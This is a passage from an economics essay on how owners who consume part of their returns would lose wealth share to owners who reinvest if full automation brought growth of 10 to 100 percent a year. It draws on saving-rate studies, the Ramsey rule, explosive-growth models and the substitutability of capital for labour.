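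Growth might also speed up while Ben is spending. Christiano sketched a future in which the world economy doubles in ten years, then five, then two, then one, then half a year. He called this kind of extrapolation speculative and had little idea when it would start, but the sequence is useful for comparing the three habits when growth accelerates. The next table gives Ben's wealth as a percentage of Ada's, assuming that hers doubles each time the economy does.

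| Years elapsed | Ada's wealth | Ben spends 4% of wealth | Ben spends half of income | Ben spends $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 million | 67% | 71% | 64% |
| 15 | $4 million | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| 17 | $8 million | 51% | 35% | 53% |
| 18 | $16 million | 49% | 25% | 53% |
| 18.5 | $32 million | 48% | 18% | 53% |

For the first ten years, Ben's wealth relative to Ada's is about the same whichever spending habit he has, though he is slightly better off with the habit of spending half of his income. If he keeps that habit, his wealth relative to Ada's falls from a half to less than a fifth in the last three and a half years. If he instead spends $50,000 a year, nearly all of his loss relative to Ada comes in the slow early years, when that sum is still a large part of what he owns.

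## How much would owners spend if returns were very high?

Ben's three spending habits lead to very different outcomes at high returns, so how fast real owners would lose ground depends on how they would spend. Economists have evidence on how households, universities and rich families spend at ordinary returns, and a theory of how someone who plans ahead would change their spending when the return rises.

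### What households save now

Saez and Zucman (2016), in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913*, estimated how much Americans at different levels of wealth save. Tax records do not show saving directly, so they counted as saving any increase in a group's wealth that rising asset prices could not explain. They estimated that the bottom 90 percent of wealth-holders have saved about 3 percent of their income on average, the next 9 percent about 15 percent, and the top 1 percent between 20 and 25 percent. These figures include profits that companies keep on their owners' behalf. Saez and Zucman measure income before tax, so the rest of the top group's income went to taxes as well as consumption.

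Saez and Zucman's estimates include a real case of people losing share because they saved less. The bottom 90 percent saved 5 to 10 percent of their income around 1980, but their saving rate was about minus 5 percent in the mid-2000s, when many families borrowed heavily against their homes. Saez and Zucman calculate that if this group had saved 3 percent every year from the mid-1980s, it would have owned 30 percent of American wealth in 2012 instead of 23 percent.

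The method treats the top 1 percent as if it had the same members every year, although people move in and out. Van Langenhove (2025), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, followed individual households from 2001 to 2021 and found that this method exaggerates how much saving rates differ between rich and poor. In his data, saving as a fraction of labour income rises strongly with wealth, but saving as a fraction of wealth is stable or rises only moderately. The second measure matters more here because it is the rate at which a household's wealth grows. His survey includes too few of the very richest households to support strong conclusions about them. Poorer households also keep up partly by saving from their wages, which they would lose under full automation.

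Norway taxes wealth as well as income, so its registers record what nearly every household owns. Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2021) used them in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* to study the years 2005 to 2015. Leaving out capital gains, households with positive wealth typically saved about 7 percent of their income, whether they were modestly or extremely rich. With capital gains included, the rate rose to as much as 50 percent for the richest 1 percent. The rich saved about the same share of their pay and dividends as other people, but they owned more shares and property and did not sell when prices rose.

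The Norwegian owners' choice to hold on to their assets may be a poor guide to what owners would do in an AI boom that raised what capital earns. Fagereng and colleagues think that asset prices rose mainly because returns fell, not because the assets paid out more. A flat that doubles in price while its rent stays the same gives a long-term owner no more to live on. In their model, if dividends had grown instead, owners would have sold some assets to spend part of the future income early. Inertia could still limit spending in such a boom. Fagereng and colleagues cite evidence that people spend much less of a capital gain than of a dividend, so owners might spend less if their companies kept the profits and let the share price rise.

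Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, reached a different answer for the United States. They compared the wealth of households aged 48 to 62, including pensions and Social Security, with what they had earned over their working lives. Wealth was about 0.25 times earnings in each of the bottom six tenths of earners and 0.82 times earnings in the top tenth. Without unrealised capital gains, the ratio was still 0.71 for the top 2 percent, against about 0.20 for the bottom six tenths.

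The studies disagree partly because the Norwegian one defines the rich by wealth and the American one by lifetime earnings. Llanes and colleagues point out that among Norwegians aged 30 to 59, the wealthiest also save a larger share of their income. They think affluent retirees and young heirs pull down the average for the rich. But these retirees and heirs most resemble owners in an automated economy, because they live on wealth rather than work. The fact that high earners save a lot is weaker evidence of how they would behave without earnings.

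### Institutions with written rules

American university endowments spent 4.9 percent of their assets in fiscal 2025 and 4.8 percent the year before, according to the annual NACUBO-Commonfund survey. The 657 institutions surveyed earned 10.9 percent in fiscal 2025 and averaged 7.7 percent a year over the decade, as reported in ThinkAdvisor's *Endowments Had Stable Returns, Boosted Spending in FY25* (2026). They spent about 45 percent of the 2025 return, or 64 percent of the ten-year average. New gifts replaced part of what they spent. The average net outflow was 2.2 percent of assets among the institutions in Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 College and University Investment Pool Returns*.

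Endowments rarely change their target spending rate. In Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices FY 2025* (2026), 91 percent of institutions reported the same target as the year before. If they kept their rules during a boom, their spending would depend heavily on how those rules are written. Several keep the payout between 3 and 6 percent of the endowment's current value, so they would spend a fraction of their wealth, as Ben does. A few cap the payout at 105 or 110 percent of the previous year's. Suppose an endowment of $100 million doubles every year, pays out $5 million at the end of the first year and then raises the payout by 10 percent a year. By the fifth year it would be spending less than half a percent of its assets.

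Foundations that pay out the 5 percent minimum also spend a fraction of wealth. Norway's government has a different rule for its oil fund. Over time, it may spend the fund's expected real return, which it estimated at 4 percent until 2017 and 3 percent since. At today's returns, the Norwegian rule and the American minimum lead to similar spending as a share of wealth. If Norway's government came to expect a real return of 30 percent and kept the rule, it could spend 30 percent of the fund every year. If it did, the fund would grow only from new oil money, while a foundation earning the same return and paying out 5 percent would grow by about 25 percent a year.

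Neither rule has been tested at returns that high. If a university's endowment income rose twentyfold, students, staff and politicians would ask for some of it, and the trustees could change the spending rule at a meeting.

### How quickly family fortunes shrink

Only 34 of the names on *Forbes* magazine's first list of the 400 richest Americans, published in 1982, were still on the list in 2014, according to Arnott, Bernstein and Wu in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*. Great fortunes typically lost half their real value about every 14 years and about 70 percent from one generation to the next, according to a summary of their results in Conversable Economist's *Causes of Wealth Inequality* (2015). Arnott and colleagues attribute these losses to poor returns, investment fees, taxes, charitable gifts, division among heirs and spending.

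Halving every 14 years means shrinking by about 5 percent a year. If these fortunes earned 5 percent after inflation, their owners must have lost about 10 percent of their value each year in one way or another. That probably overstates the normal drain, because people often reach such a list when their assets are unusually expensive, and some of the later fall is those prices coming back down. Inherited fortunes also seem to last longer than the turnover suggests. Korom, Lutter and Beckert (2017) found that heirs were more likely than self-made entrepreneurs to stay on the list between 1982 and 2013.

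A fortune can become a smaller share of total wealth without shrinking. Zheng (2021) followed top American fortunes from 1982 to 2018 and found that the wealth of newly rich households grew faster than that of older ones. Over long periods, the arrival of new households explained more than 80 percent of the rise in the top group's share. The economic historians Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins traced English families with rare surnames over a longer period. ThinkAdvisor (2018) reports that the families who were richest between 1858 and 1887 kept most of their money, which eroded at a steady rate even when estate taxes became much harsher.

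If a family splits its fortune among three heirs every 30 years, each heir's wealth grows about 3.7 percentage points a year more slowly than the family's total, whatever the return. With two heirs, the figure is 2.3 points. The family loses nothing by dividing its money, so this matters only if the owner is an individual rather than the family. The slowdown would also be small compared with the returns in a boom. At a continuously compounded return of 100 percent a year, an untouched fortune would double 43 times between one division and the next.

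Heirs could spend much more if they treated a high return as income. Trammell and Patel argue that occasional splurges have been an important limit on family fortunes and would be the only limit left after full automation. They expect rich families to respond by investing in ways to limit what their descendants can spend. Trusts already do this to some extent, and AI agents may be able to commit to a policy more firmly than people can. If this worked, a family's wealth could still be reinvested even if its members were eager to spend it.

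### An owner who plans ahead

Economists use two numbers to describe a person who plans ahead. The first, *impatience*, written ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which someone discounts future enjoyment merely because it comes later. If ρ is 1 percent, a pleasure a year away counts for 1 percent less than the same pleasure today. The second, θ (theta), measures *reluctance to shift spending over time*. When a person's spending rises by 1 percent, one more dollar becomes worth θ percent less to them. Someone with a high θ prefers steady spending and gains little from living modestly now to live lavishly later.

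Suppose Ben skips a dollar of spending today and spends the proceeds a year from now. The dollar earns the return r in the meantime. But he discounts the later enjoyment by ρ, and if his spending has grown at a rate g, the extra dollar is worth θ × g less because he is richer by then. If the return is larger than these two losses combined, he should save more. If it is smaller, he should save less. His plan is the best available when the two sides are equal:

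r = ρ + θ × g, which gives g = (r − ρ)/θ

This is the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who worked on optimal saving in the 1920s. If Ben has no wages and the return stays constant, doubling his wealth doubles every part of his best plan, so he always spends the same fraction of what he owns. His wealth therefore also grows at (r − ρ)/θ, and his consumption rate is whatever remains of the return:

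c = r − (r − ρ)/θ

Fagereng and colleagues use the same rule as a benchmark for their Norwegian data. If θ is 2 and ρ is 1 percent, Ben spends 3 percent of his wealth a year when the return is 5 percent, 15.5 percent when the return is 30 percent, and 50.5 percent when the return is 100 percent. The next table keeps ρ at 1 percent and varies θ.

| θ | Spending at a 5% return | Spending at a 30% return | Spending at a 100% return |
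|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of wealth | 1% of wealth | 1% of wealth |
| 2 | 3% | 15.5% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 20.3% | 67% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 27.1% | 90.1% |

Blume and Easley's traders, whose spending did not depend on the return, have a θ of 1. When θ is above 1, the prospect of being richer later raises spending more than the reward for saving lowers it, so spending rises with the return. At very high returns, Ben spends close to 1 − 1/θ of his income, which is half if θ is 2 and two thirds if θ is 3. Even a patient, well-informed planner can therefore end up spending a roughly fixed share of income, and so lose ground faster as growth speeds up.

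A higher return widens the gap between two owners' wealth growth rates if they differ in θ, but not if they differ only in ρ. Suppose both have a θ of 2, but one has a ρ of 1 percent and the other 3 percent. The more impatient owner's wealth grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly at any return, so it halves relative to the other's every 69 years. Now suppose both have a ρ of 1 percent, but one has a θ of 1 and the other a θ of 2. At a return of 5 percent, the gap is 2 points, and the wealth of the owner with the higher θ halves relative to the other's every 35 years. At 30 percent, the gap is 14.5 points and the halving time is 4.8 years. At 100 percent, the gap is 49.5 points and the halving time is 1.4 years.

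An owner who fears losing everything acts as if he were more impatient. With a 10 percent yearly risk of confiscation in mind, he plans as if ρ were 10 points higher, and if his θ is 2, he spends an extra 5 percent of his wealth each year. If his rival feels safe, the gap between their yearly growth rates widens by 5 points, whatever the return. Bond and Kremens show that a lower return is also mathematically equivalent to greater impatience, since only the difference r − ρ enters the rule.

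Owners with a θ below 1 spend less when returns are higher. With a θ of 0.5 and a ρ of 3 percent, an owner spends 1 percent of wealth at a return of 5 percent and nothing at 6 percent. Above 6 percent, no best plan exists, because the owner could always do better by putting off spending a little longer. Bond and Kremens rule out such cases by assuming that ρ is larger than (1 − θ) times the return. At explosive returns, that assumption excludes nearly everyone with a θ much below 1, including the people who would behave most like Ada.

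### How large is θ?

Most studies estimate 1/θ, which is how strongly people's spending plans respond to interest rates. In 2015 the economist Tomáš Havránek pooled 2,735 published estimates. After correcting for researchers' tendency to discard negative and insignificant results, he put the average from studies of people who own assets at 0.3 to 0.4, or a θ of about 2.5 to 3.3. Michael Best and co-authors later estimated 1/θ at about 0.1, or a θ of about 10, from how British mortgage borrowers responded to jumps in the interest rate at certain loan sizes.

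If either estimate held in a boom, owners would spend most of a very high return. At a return of 100 percent, an owner with a θ of 3 would spend 67 percent of their wealth a year, and their fortune would halve relative to Ada's about every year. But the estimates come from people who were mostly wage earners and faced interest rates that differed by a few percentage points, so they don't show that θ would stay the same if someone's spending rose a hundredfold.

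Ordinary saving rates cannot settle the matter. Dividing the growth rate (r − ρ)/θ by the return gives the saving rate as a fraction of income, (r − ρ)/(θ × r). At a return of 5 percent, Norway's typical 7 percent fits an owner with a ρ of 1 percent and a θ of 11.4. It fits equally well an owner with a ρ of 4.3 percent and a θ of 2. Two such neighbours would have identical accounts today. At a return of 100 percent, the first would spend 91 percent of wealth a year and the second 52, and the first neighbour's fortune would halve relative to the second's in less than two years. (The calculation ignores risk, old age and any difference between the return people earn and the one they expect, all of which affect real saving.)

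The theory also assumes that people adjust at once. Suppose Ben has $1 million, a θ of 2 and a ρ of 1 percent, and the return jumps from 5 to 100 percent. His best plan is to raise his spending immediately from $30,000 a year to $505,000, which leaves him with 36 percent of Ada's wealth after two years. If he keeps spending $30,000 because he doesn't notice the change or can't think what to buy, he has 97 percent. Slow reactions would therefore protect consuming owners' share of wealth, at least at first, and a good adviser who persuaded Ben to spend more would speed up his loss of share.

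### Owners who run out of things to buy

Ben might reach a point where he wanted nothing more. If he then left the rest of his return invested, he would spend a fixed amount each year, as in the previous section. The sooner he was satisfied, the more of his share he would keep. Suppose he and Ada each start with $1 million and the return is 100 percent. He ends up with 97 percent of Ada's wealth if $30,000 a year is enough for him, and 49.5 percent if he needs $505,000.

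If he wants to spend more until he reaches $5 million a year, he loses most of the ground before then. Suppose he spends 50.5 percent of his wealth each year until he reaches that level, which takes about 4.6 years. He then has almost $10 million and Ada has $103 million. His wealth later falls from almost 10 percent of hers to about 5 percent in the long run.

A higher return reduces the capital needed to pay for a fixed level of spending, so people who don't want to spend beyond a certain amount would have surplus income much sooner in a boom than they would today.

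A gradually weakening desire to spend has a very different effect from a fixed limit on spending. Suppose each extra $1,000 of yearly spending makes a further dollar worth about 4 percent less to Ben, however much he already spends. Economists call this exponential utility. At $200,000 a year, another dollar is worth about a thousandth as much to him as it was at $30,000. Very high returns could still lead him to spend more.

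The earlier reasoning about skipping a dollar still applies, except that the dollar now loses value with each *dollar* that Ben's spending rises and not with each *percent*. Write a for the rate of that loss, here 0.00004 per dollar, and k for the number of dollars by which his yearly spending rises each year. The best plan satisfies

r = ρ + a × k, which gives k = (r − ρ)/a

So his spending rises by the same number of dollars, k, every year. To pay for spending that starts at C and rises by k a year, he needs wealth of C/r + k/r². Each year C rises by k, so his wealth must rise by k/r, which equals (r − ρ)/(a × r). He saves that same amount every year no matter how rich he gets, and it can never exceed 1/a, or $25,000, however high the return. His wealth therefore grows linearly, while Ada's compounds.

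With $1 million, a return of 5 percent and a ρ of 1 percent, he saves $20,000 a year and spends $30,000. At a return of 100 percent, he saves $24,750 and spends about $975,000. After ten years at that return, he has $1.25 million and Ada has $22 billion.

Ben spends so much because money he never spends is worth nothing to him, so he gains from spending an extra dollar even though it is worth very little. He would have a reason to leave the money invested if he cared about his heirs, a cause or his standing among other owners, or if he valued wealth for its own sake, as people do in *Optimal Savings with Preference for Wealth*.

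An owner whose wants have a true limit has no such reason either. Once he is satisfied, he loses nothing by reinvesting the surplus, giving it away or letting relatives spend it. His share of wealth would then depend on what his adviser does with the surplus and how he responds to people who ask for it.

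## How likely is growth of 10 to 100 percent a year?

Ben's heaviest losses came at returns of around 100 percent a year. No whole economy has ever paid its owners that much, so the danger to him depends partly on whether growth could become that fast.

World output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, according to David Roodman's figures for Open Philanthropy, a growth rate of 3.7 percent a year. Doubling would take 7.3 years at 10 percent, 2.6 years at 30 percent and one year at 100 percent. Output per person in the most advanced countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 35 years. China had the fastest long spell of growth of any large country, averaging a little under 10 percent a year on official figures for three decades after 1978, while workers left farms for factories and companies adopted technology that already existed abroad. For world output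 to grow by 10 percent a year, the whole world would have to match China's pace, including the countries that have no more advanced economies to copy.

The longer record gives mixed evidence. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, pointed out that world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent within a few decades. A simple curve that Roodman fitted to the data reaches infinite output in 2047, though this is not taken as a literal forecast. But growth per person in the leading countries has held steady for about 150 years.

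Davidson's explanation was that more ideas used to mean more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, richer families began having fewer children, which broke the loop. AI could restore it if output could buy machines that do what the extra people once did. In 2021 he thought growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was also highly plausible.

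### Output that buys its own workers

Today, a company that keeps buying machines without hiring anyone soon runs out of people to operate them. Each extra machine adds less output, so investment alone cannot keep an economy growing. With full automation, a factory can sell its output and buy a second building, more machines, and the robots and chips to run them. The second factory produces as much as the first, and together they can pay for two more. The growth rate then depends on how long a factory takes to pay for a copy of itself.

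Growth would not only be fast but would keep accelerating if machines also did enough of the research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write output as

Y = A × K^β

where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. If β is 1, twice as many machines make twice as much. Research raises A, but further improvements get harder to find. The economist Philip Trammell, co-author of *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cites an estimate that over the last century research effort had to grow three times as fast as the productivity it was meant to raise. On that estimate, doubling research raises A by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. If an economy doubles both its machines and its research, output therefore more than doubles whenever β exceeds about two thirds. Each round of reinvestment then pays for a proportionally bigger next round.

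Trammell doubts that this can be pushed to extremes. In an interview with the research institute Epoch AI, he said that more engineers can improve an assembly line faster, but no number of them can make unlimited progress in five minutes. He added that the speedup could also be underestimated, since larger AI minds might avoid the coordination problems that slow big human teams. Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude in their literature survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own. The case for fast, steady growth is therefore stronger than the case for growth that accelerates without limit.

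Steady growth needs no new technology, but it does need cheap AI workers and enough saving. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the hardware that replaces one worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the fraction of output that the economy invests. They estimate that this hardware cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, so the economy would have to invest 20 percent of output, or 40 percent if machines wear out at around 30 percent a year. If matching a human brain takes ten times as much computation as they assumed, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. A tenfold fall in hardware prices would offset the extra computation, and would take a little over eight years at the pace of improvement they cite.

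They put the odds at about even that widespread automation and then explosive growth will both happen this century. They warn that the models behind this estimate extrapolate far beyond anything economists have observed.

In Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner chooses how to divide output between consumption and investment. Spending on chips and research makes AI capable of more tasks, automation raises output, and higher output pays for more chips. If the planner is unsure whether AI will ever automate everything, it invests later or less. Users choose the assumptions, so the model produces scenarios, not a forecast. It also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, partly because including AI's effect on general research would often make output infinite.

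### How quickly factories could copy themselves

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates the speed of this process. He starts from government tables that record what each American industry buys from the others. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, coal and electricity, and machinery makers buy steel. From these tables he computes the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if it made no consumer goods and reinvested all its output. He assumes full automation but no other new technology.

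A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Buildings, machinery and power supply take much longer. The next table follows the calculation in the first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with factories running day and night as they would in a war. Each row adds one more cost to those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Maximum growth rate | Time to double |
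|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 85% | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 79% | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 70% | 12 months |
| New buildings and equipment take time to enter use | 59% | 14 months |
| Owners consume part of the output | 32% | 26 months |

These are continuous rates, so 59 percent means 80 percent growth over a full year. The last row matches a planner with a θ of 1.5 and a yearly impatience of 10 percent, who consumes about 45 percent of income. Consumption slows growth more than robots, mining and construction delays combined.

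Binder found similar results for other rich countries. He also counts a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Rose Hadshar among those that agree with his. In *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he gives a headline estimate of about one doubling a year, even under heavy regulation.

An economy could not start growing at that speed, because today's factories make too many consumer goods and too few machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but utilities lag behind. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, growing by only about 19 percent a year, and would then double again in the next two years.

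Other production methods could raise the maximum. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes the offices and payroll departments that exist only because companies employ people. He also allows cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and revives older methods that used more labour and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill, for example, tied up less capital per ton than a modern one, which is an advantage when robots provide the labour. His central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months. It combines several uncertain adjustments, so it deserves less confidence than the one-year figure.

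### What could hold growth back

The case for growth of 10 to 100 percent a year depends mostly on the assumption of full automation. Binder argues that a few tasks machines couldn't do would matter little, because displaced workers could move to them. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

Twentyfold growth, a little over four doublings, would leave an owner who saves half his income with less than a quarter of the wealth of one who reinvests everything. But the calculation assumes that a displaced driver can do whatever work remains. *GATE* can also represent the opposite extreme, in which displaced workers never find another job. Reality probably lies somewhere in between.

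Even a large one-off gain could arrive slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people still do a tenth of all tasks, machines can supply practically unlimited amounts of the rest, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Output then rises about 32-fold, which works out to growth of 41 percent a year if spread over ten years, but 12 percent if spread over thirty. They consider this argument shakier than their others, because supplying unlimited machine labour would take far more chips than exist.

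Counting the tasks AI can do can be misleading. Trammell describes a colleague who had to write him an email and then discuss it on a video call. An AI system could have written the email, but she would have had to study its wording before the call, so writing it herself was faster. If much work is like this, automating half of a worker's tasks could have no effect until AI can do the other half. Growth would then come later and more suddenly than task-based models predict.

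Energy is the tightest physical limit. Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust oil reserves, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he finds that replacing fossil fuels with present-day solar power cuts the maximum growth rate from 115 to 48 percent a year, which is still a doubling every 17 months. Much lighter panels, which need technology that nobody yet makes at scale, could in principle generate as much energy within days as it took to make them.

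Ores seem less of a problem, since mining is only about 1 percent of output, but people disagree about chips. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that scaling up advanced chip factories could be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but said he had not studied the question in detail. A small part can still halt growth if nothing can replace it, so the objection remains open.

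Governments might also forbid or delay the build-out. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They point to Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated and Parliament had abandoned by the 1840s. But they concede that advanced AI needs large, visible computing facilities, which makes it easier to police than it seemed a decade earlier. Binder expects any country that refuses robots to lose out to one that allows them. By his figures, delay alone would not stop growth. If new buildings took two years on average to enter use, the maximum rate would fall from 79 to 49 percent a year. A lasting agreement among the few countries able to build such an economy might stop growth, but his tables don't cover whether they would reach one.

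### What forecasters expect

Most economists expect growth far below 10 percent a year. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1 percent to American output over a decade, although Binder objects that his analysis essentially assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities. An older survey in Davidson's report asked experts about growth up to 2100, and all of them gave at least a 90 percent chance that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average. The organisers did not mention AI or the long acceleration in growth before 1900, so the answers are weak evidence of what the experts would expect after full automation.

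The Forecasting Research Institute did ask about AI in a newer survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expects American growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in a typical medium-run official or private forecast. At 2.5 percent, output doubles in 28 years.

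The average economist surveyed gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). In the fastest scenario, AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) reports that respondents thought growth could then reach levels not seen since the Second World War.

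Binder says that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen. The survey fits this only partly, because its respondents imagined very capable AI and still expected growth far below his figures. Some of the difference may arise because the survey described AI that can do "many" tasks, and the tasks it cannot do may hold back the rest. Respondents may also have expected companies, power grids and laws to adjust slowly. Neither Binder nor the respondents have evidence from a fully automated economy.

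The surge in spending on AI data centres is weak evidence on whether growth will reach 10 to 100 percent a year. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If data-centre spending goes from 1 to 2 percent of output in a year, it adds about one point to that year's growth, less whatever the country imports for it, and nothing further if it then stays at 2. Data centres can also draw builders and electricians away from other projects, which offsets some of the gain. A self-sustaining boom would need AI and robots to replace the people who build the data centres, power plants and chip factories. Binder notes that today's economy has few autonomous robots and is short of the machine tools needed to make more.

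Such a boom could still start without showing up in national statistics. Suppose an automated sector makes up 1 percent of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent a year. Total growth is about 3 percent in the first year, just under 9 percent after three years, and over 30 percent after about five and a half. The sector takes over total output by the same arithmetic that lets Ada take over total wealth. Ordinary growth figures in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against rapid growth in the 2030s, though they are not evidence for it.

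### Growth is not the owners' return

A reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all the cars if the economy kept doubling. The fastest growth wouldn't require many car buyers, because nearly all output would be machines that make more machines. The growth rate therefore depends on how much owners choose to reinvest.

Suppose all income comes from capital, and capital earns a return r. If owners save a fraction s of their income, the capital stock grows by s × r a year, and so does output when output is proportional to capital. Hence

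growth = saving rate × return, or return = growth / saving rate

If an economy grows by 30 percent a year and saves half its income, its owners must be earning a return of 60 percent a year. At Binder's maximum growth rates, owners save everything, so their return equals the growth rate. The table shows annual growth at several returns, including his 59 percent and the 95 percent for factories that never stop.

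| Return | Owners save 20% | Owners save 50% | Owners save 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| 59% | 13% | 34% | 60% |
| 95% | 21% | 61% | 114% |
| 150% | 35% | 112% | 232% |

Once factories can copy themselves at anything like these speeds, output can grow 10 percent a year with only modest saving. Growth of 30 percent a year requires owners to save about half of a 59 percent return. Output can double every year only if owners reinvest nearly everything or production methods improve well beyond today's.

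The rule does not describe today's economy, in which growth comes largely from better technology and wages make up most of income. It would also need adjusting if technology kept improving after full automation. If 10 points of a 30 percent growth rate came from new technology, saving half of income would imply a return of 40 percent, not 60. The rule also takes the return as given, but the return might fall as capital accumulates. *GATE* cannot help here, because it does not model interest rates and treats all households as one.

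The return matters more to Ben than the growth rate does. If he and the economy as a whole both spend half their income, he keeps pace with total wealth at first, as Piketty's calculation implies. But at a return of 60 percent, his wealth halves relative to Ada's every 2.3 years, twice as fast as at 30 percent.

Slower growth would not necessarily protect an owner who consumes. Suppose the economy grows by 10 percent a year because its owners save a fifth of what they earn. The return on wealth is then 50 percent a year. If Ada starts with 1 percent of all wealth and reinvests everything while everyone else still saves a fifth, she owns half of all wealth after eleven and a half years. By then the economy is growing by 30 percent a year.

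## Would returns fall as capital piles up, and would wages protect those who spend?

Ada overtakes everyone else in that example because she earns 50 percent a year however much capital she accumulates. Her return could not stay that high in an economy that needs workers. If she keeps adding machines while the number of workers stays the same, each new machine adds less to output than the last, so her return falls. Each worker has more equipment to use, so wages rise. Ben could benefit because Ada's wealth would grow more slowly and because his wage would not depend on what he owns.

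### How easily machines replace workers

The size of both benefits depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labour. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, capital and labour are *gross substitutes*, and the owners' share of income grows as capital accumulates. When it is below 1, they are *gross complements*, and the owners' share shrinks. Trammell and Patel illustrate complements with hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them.

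One standard formula for output covers both cases:

Y = [K^γ / 3 + 2 × L^γ / 3]^(1/γ)

K is the amount of machinery and L the amount of labour, each measured relative to its starting level, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − γ). When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^(1/3) × L^(2/3). In this example, owners initially receive a third of all income, workers receive two thirds, and capital earns 9 percent a year. The table shows what happens if capital then grows tenfold, with the same workers and technology.

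| Elasticity | Return, from 9% | Wages, as a multiple of their starting level | Owners' share of income, from 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.2 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 1.7 | 61% |
| Unlimited | 9% | 1.0 | 83% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, owners have ten times as much capital but together earn only a fifth of what they earned before. Trammell and Patel compare these owners to people who own the oases in a desert. Any one of them can get richer by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that they all earn less. At an unlimited elasticity, a machine is as good as a worker at everything and the return never falls. The calculations for Ada and Ben have so far assumed an unlimited elasticity.

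When returns fall, owners who spend a share of their income fall behind more slowly, but the fortunes of owners who spend a share of their wealth can start to shrink. If Ben spends half of his income, he loses 4.5 points a year to Ada at a return of 9 percent and about 1 point at 1.9 percent. If he spends 4 percent of his wealth each year, he loses 4 points at either return, but at 1.9 percent his fortune also shrinks.

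### Piketty's past and future

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Piketty argued that wealth keeps concentrating from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. Income inequality, however, keeps widening only if capital is a gross substitute for labour. Trammell and Patel argued in December 2025 that Piketty was wrong about the past because capital was not a gross substitute for labour, but that AI will make it one.

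Trammell and Patel's evidence about the past is fairly strong. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. When countries have equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to pay a smaller share of income to owners. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarce input. Piketty's main evidence to the contrary was that capital was scarcer in mid-century Britain and France than before or since, yet its share of income dipped. Trammell and Patel cite a 2014 paper by Matthew Rognlie, who found the opposite pattern once he left out housing and accounted for depreciation and changing prices.

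Piketty defended his view differently. He wrote, "I do not believe in the basic neoclassical model", in a reply quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, and added that things would be almost as bad even if the model were true. The elasticity matters less if bargaining power, rather than what an extra machine adds to output, sets wages and returns.

### The most patient household

Frank Ramsey, who devised the saving rule for an owner who plans ahead, conjectured at the end of his 1928 paper that if households differ in impatience, society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for households that cannot borrow against their future wages.

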